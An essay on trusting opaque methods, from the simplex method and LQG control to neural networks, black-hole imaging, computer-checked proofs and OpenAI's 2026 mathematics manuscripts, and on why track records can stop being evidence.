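| Elimination and the simplex method | Known | Yes, in exact arithmetic | Partly known | Many bad cases known | Largely known | Still partial after more than 60 years |
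| Optimal (LQG) control | Known | Yes, for the model | Known only if the model is accurate | Not known | Not known | 17 years |
| Circuits and detectors found by search | Layout known, physics not always | None, only scores | Known for a few designs | Found by testing | Found by testing | Months for three detectors, still incomplete for Thompson's circuit |
| Large programs | Written down, but too long for one reader | None, only tests | Mostly known to the authors | Found fault by fault | Often known to the authors | No wait at first, but later teams can lose it |
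| Training neural networks | Known | Only in simple cases | Disputed | Found mostly by trial | Found mostly by trial | For batch normalization, no agreed account after 11 years |
| Trained language models | All recorded | None | Partly known for some short prompts | Found by testing | Known for some features | Not yet |

Engineers usually know the steps of a method, because they or their computers have to carry them out. The column about success in practice has the most gaps, because filling it would require describing the inputs as well as the method, and nobody has a good description of the matrices, photographs and sentences that users supply.

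The last column is a poor measure of difficulty. Users of LQG lacked Doyle's result for 17 years, but it took only two pages of algebra, which someone could have done in 1961. Many able people have worked for much longer on why elimination succeeds and have explained only part of it.

### Who could supply the missing knowledge

The gaps in the table have different causes, so they need different remedies. A child who multiplies by rote lacks something the teacher knows, and a lesson would supply it. In the 1890s, no one could tell Heaviside's readers what kind of number p was. Users of elimination lack a theory of the equations people use it to solve, and studying the algorithm alone may never produce one.

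With LQG, engineers had a true theorem but expected more from it than it guaranteed, so somebody had to check what would happen if an assumption were slightly false. Thompson's circuit came from a search that could break the rules that keep ordinary designs understandable. An engineer can restore those rules, perhaps losing some performance, or study the design afterwards, as Krenn's group did. At Three Mile Island, the knowledge existed but had not reached the operators, and a company can help prevent that by passing on warnings and keeping experienced people.

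None of this helps much with the weights of a language model. Nobody wrote them, and no document records why each one has the value it does. The team that trained Claude 3.5 Haiku had to experiment on it to find out how it adds numbers.

The causes can also combine. When agents rewrote Bun, a model whose workings nobody fully understands produced a program that no single person had read in full.

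### Husserl's mathematician and the machine-learning engineer

Husserl's comparison of science to a machine that anyone can learn to operate seems to suit engineers who train neural networks. It closely fits the training procedure, where Husserl would have recognised sedimentation. The slope of the loss is an ordinary derivative, and an engineer may compute it with a ready-made function and never think about limits, but could find the reasoning behind it in a textbook.

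The trained network fits less well. In the school problem about distances, the term −24x corresponded to nothing in the drawing, but anyone could say what x stood for and how the term had arisen. Most numbers in a network can't be explained in this way. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, quotes Humphreys's suggestion that some of what networks represent may be aspects of the world "to which humans are not accustomed, and perhaps not even able to interpret".

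Husserl's remedy was to think the original thought again, but nobody ever had the thought that would explain a language model's weights. The training text contains a great deal of human thinking, but no person worked out the arrangement of weights that uses it. Blumenberg's defence of technique doesn't cover this case either, because there was no earlier insight to give up.

Even when there is no earlier explanation to recover, researchers can still discover one. Boge's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* describes a network that learned to sort data from particle collisions. Physicists do this by working out the masses of particles that exist only briefly between the collision and the detector. The network failed when researchers removed the information about those masses from the data, so it had evidently been using them too. Nanda's network turned out to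 use familiar trigonometry, and the detector design used a trick that Russian physicists already knew.

These successes may give too hopeful an impression, because in each case people recognised something they already had a concept for. If a network relied on a pattern that no one had a concept for, researchers would probably see only unexplained activity, like the error nodes in Anthropic's graphs. Nobody knows how much of a large model relies on such patterns.

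### Believing what nobody can inspect

Someone who doesn't need to understand a system may still want to know whether to believe it. According to Crooked Timber, Humphreys realised about thirty years ago that neural networks could be useful despite being inscrutable, because physicists were already using simulations that nobody could inspect in practice.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a full defence of this attitude in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They called it computational reliabilism. It applies an older idea in philosophy, that a person has good reason for a belief if it comes from a process that mostly produces true ones. People were entitled to trust their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. In the same way, scientists may believe a simulation whose steps they can't follow if they have grounds for thinking it reliable. Durán and Formanek name four such grounds:

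- checks that the program solves its equations properly and that its results agree with observation
- robustness, meaning that the results survive changes in the assumptions
- a history of successes and failures with similar simulations
- the knowledge of the experts who build and use them

The difficulty is that "mostly" and "reliable" mean nothing until somebody specifies the cases. A child using the shortcut for multiplying by 11 has a perfect record if the worksheet includes only numbers for which it works. Durán and Formanek partly answer this, since a record is only one of their four grounds, and an expert would know to try 47, where the shortcut fails. But then the justification depends partly on the expert's understanding, when it was supposed to come from reliability.

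Emily Sullivan (2022) asked instead whether scientists can learn about the world from a model they can't see into, and thought they often can. In her view, the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is meant to represent. One of her examples is a network that identifies melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already knew that melanomas look different from harmless moles, and why appearance matters, so the network can add to what they understand. Another network was supposed to tell people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. No comparable science connects faces with orientation, so even if the network guessed accurately, scientists wouldn't know what it was relying on, which could be glasses, make-up or the angle of the camera.

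Boge replies that a good link is not enough, because scientists may still not know what the network has learned. His example is AlphaFold2, which has predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins, while experiments have established about 300,000. Biologists know a great deal about how a protein's sequence relates to its shape and can test predictions in the laboratory. They also want to know why a protein folds as it does, which the predictions alone don't explain.

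Boge also notes, in the reliabilists' favour, that the makers of a measuring instrument often understand it only partly, from rules of thumb and practical experience, and understand it even less once it has to work with other manufacturers' parts. Physicists deal with this by repeatedly estimating the uncertainties and reducing them where they can. Very little science could be done if it required fully transparent instruments.

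### Pictures of black holes

The Event Horizon Telescope is a good test of these positions, because nobody can visit a black hole to check whether a picture is right. The telescope combines radio dishes around the world, which capture only scattered samples of the incoming waves. Many very different images fit the same samples, so astronomers use several imaging programs with different assumptions. They trust the bright ring that nearly all the programs produce, but not the bright spots on it, whose positions differ between programs.

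All this takes a long time. An image from the 2018 observations came out only in 2024, and future telescopes will collect far more data. A neural network could do some of the work much faster. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers may trust such a network without seeing inside it if its training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities and the researchers keep track of any bias their choices introduce. The researchers must also test it first on objects that other methods have already examined. Where no such results exist, its answers must agree with those of independent methods.

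A search of the Hubble telescope's archive shows how this can work. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails in old images, and a network trained on their marks flagged 2,487 more possible trails. Scientists confirmed 1,701 of these, or about 68%. So the network deserved trust only in combination with the people who checked its finds. The example also fits Sullivan's account, because astronomers know well what an asteroid trail looks like and why.

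Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence if they share a flaw. Suppose two programs are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. But if half of each program's errors come from one shared mistaken assumption, both will be wrong at least 5% of the time. Doboszewski and Elder raise this doubt about PRIMO, a program that learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots and produced a picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87 about twice as sharp as the official one. The range of masses in the simulations depended partly on an estimate from the official image, which was made from the same observations as PRIMO's picture. The two pictures therefore can't count as independent, and the extra sharpness comes from the simulations, not the telescope.

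Astronomers compared simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy with eleven observed facts, and none of the simulations matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. The fault could lie in the physics, one of the measurements or the numerical method, and nobody can tell which. Doboszewski and Elder regard this as the most worrying opacity they found, and it doesn't come from machine learning. The case supports Sullivan in one way, since the weak point is the connection between model and object. But opacity matters too, because people who could trace each assumption through to the result would know what to repair.

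Doboszewski and Elder conclude that their case gives grounds for optimism about opaque methods elsewhere, since black holes are so hard to study. But all their conditions depend on other methods, human checkers or knowledge of the bias, so the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that trust in an opaque method seems to come mostly from things people understand better. They allow that several opaque methods might support one another if researchers could show that the methods were independent, but showing this would probably require knowing a fair amount about what each method relies on.

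They also admit that mistakes in astronomy rarely hurt anyone. It is different when a court uses a program to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, because the defendant may have a right to know the reason for the estimate, and even a perfect record of accuracy would not provide that reason.

### What the results are for

Whether reliability is enough also depends on what scientists want to do. Ratti says that scientists have "epistemic control" over a method to the extent that what it does is held to the standards of their field and somebody can trace how it reaches its results. Each condition can be met more or less fully. For example, a biologist who copies DNA in the laboratory can check each stage against accepted benchmarks and explain how the final sample was produced.

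Humphreys feared that machine learning would push scientists out of the centre of their own work. Ratti thinks Humphreys exaggerated, and uses cancer research to show why. Biologists who want to explain a cancer look for its mechanism, meaning which molecules act on which others and in what order. They can't get this from a large network, because they don't know which of its parts correspond to molecules, or whether its internal connections correspond to anything that happens in a cell. But if they only want to divide tumours into types, they can compare the network's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements, and the missing mechanism matters much less. People also choose the data, the measure of success and the balance between false alarms and missed cases.

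Ratti adds a warning, which is a reason not to accept the first half of his argument too easily. If the best tools predict well but explain badly, biologists may drift towards questions that need only prediction. They might then consider reliability enough because they had stopped asking for anything else.

### Intellectual debt

In 2019 the law professor Jonathan Zittrain used the term "intellectual debt" for the drawbacks of putting off explanations, and pointed out that medicine has always had some of this debt. A chemist at Bayer made aspirin in a usable form in 1897, but John Vane didn't show how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. In the meantime millions of people took it and mostly benefited.

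Zittrain worried about what happens when such answers accumulate. Doctors can often predict a bad interaction between two drugs if they know how both work, but otherwise they have to try the combination. Twenty unexplained drugs make 190 pairs and over a million possible combinations of two or more, so nobody could test them all. The same may happen with programs that use one another's output. PRIMO already depends on simulations whose failures astronomers can't diagnose.

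The comparison with borrowing money is misleading in one respect, because a borrower knows how much they owe and when it is due, while the harm from an unexplained method may be enormous or nonexistent. Thompson's circuit still lacks a full explanation after nearly thirty years, but this hurts nobody because nobody depends on it. With LQG, the problems first appeared in trials and simulations, where they did fairly little harm. It seems sensible to look for explanations first for methods that other people are about to build on.

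### Proofs that a machine has checked

A checked proof is better evidence than any track record because it covers every case, but it can still leave people without an explanation.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. If some map needed five, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that it couldn't contain any of them, because in each case a four-colouring of some smaller map would lead to a four-colouring of the whole. So no map needs five colours. The computer took about 1,200 hours.

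The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, that is, go through it and see that it is right. No one could do this with the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem. He thought mathematicians had accepted the theorem partly on the evidence of a computer experiment, and that anyone who called it proved had changed the meaning of "proof".

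Paul Teller replied the following year that people survey a proof to check it, and that whether they can survey it has no bearing on whether it is a proof. People are also unreliable at checking proofs. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the same theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it only eleven years later. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a general proof-checking program could verify from beginning to end. Mathematicians then had to trust only a small checker already used on many other proofs, instead of a program written for this one problem.

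This answers the worry about correctness, but Tymoczko was right that something is missing. A reader of the case list learns that four colours are enough but gets little idea why. The list also doesn't help if the problem changes. Maps on a ring-shaped surface can need seven colours, which Heawood proved in 1890 with a different and much shorter argument.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In 2026 the question became urgent for working mathematicians. On 1 August Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had released solutions to ten open problems, with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Lean does not check whether a proof credits its sources, and Scientific American reported that experts then found two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

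On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results had a Lean proof and 216 did not.

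OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on that argument. This is a small example of the debt Zittrain describes. OpenAI also reworked 14 other manuscripts, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that it found the flaws in an internal audit.

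Three of the 722 manuscripts (about 0.4%) have been withdrawn, but that isn't an error rate, because few people can have read most of them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told reporters that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that had no Lean proof. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, nobody can tell how often the model is right when it claims a proof. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so dividing 372 by 4,000 wouldn't give a success rate either.

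The model's record hardly matters for the results with Lean proofs, because a correct proof is correct no matter what found it. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given, which may differ from the one people have in mind. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0 for convenience. Lean can therefore accept a proof of a statement about fractions that includes a case where the ordinary statement is undefined.

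A related fault appeared in OpenAI's best-known result. On 8 September the company released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the paper and the Lean proof don't match, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but the computer never checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

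Many also find the papers very hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems, found it incomprehensible, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. In February, the mathematician Terence Tao had compared AI tools to a helicopter that drops people at their destination, so that they miss the benefits of the journey. That may be too gloomy, since a proof that exists can still be studied, although that work remains to be done. Other mathematicians welcomed the release.

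OpenAI changed its approach somewhat at the end of October, when it announced three more results. One was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems must take to solve. The company published the text and a Lean version, and Inc. Russia reports that three specialists will lead the checking, two of whom helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Another result was a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI has not released that proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and has said it would like to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders can judge the proof only by the company's record.

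### When a record stops being evidence

Most opaque systems have no proof that they will work, so people have to judge them by their past performance. That record supports a prediction only if the next case resembles the earlier ones, and people may not notice when it doesn't.

Doboszewski and Elder give an example in which the conditions changed. Researchers trained a network to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains from the properties of a single galaxy. They used about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes, and the estimates were accurate to about 10%. But a network trained on galaxies from one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa. Real galaxies come from neither family, so the success is little evidence of how the network would perform on them.

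A badly chosen test can make a system look much more reliable than it is. Ratti describes networks that take shortcuts, such as classifying a medical image as cancerous from non-medical information that somebody left in it. If the test images come from the same source, they will contain the same information. The network will then do well on a thousand images or a million, and the larger test will only make people more confident in a method that might fail at another hospital.

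Even a fair test can miss failures on rare inputs. After a system handles 1,000 independent cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing them all. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million successes in a row. Attackers make the problem worse by looking for rare inputs on purpose. By changing a few pixels too slightly for a person to see, they can create a picture that a network misclassifies and that would never have come up by chance.

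The system may also change. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. If people check 10,000 of a model's answers every month and a new version replaces it every three months, no version will have more than 30,000 checked answers. Even a perfect record then can't show a failure rate below about one in 10,000. Some of the old evidence will still be relevant if the versions are alike, but only someone who knows what changed can say how much. An explanation can outlast a version more easily than a test record can, provided somebody checks that the new version still works the same way.
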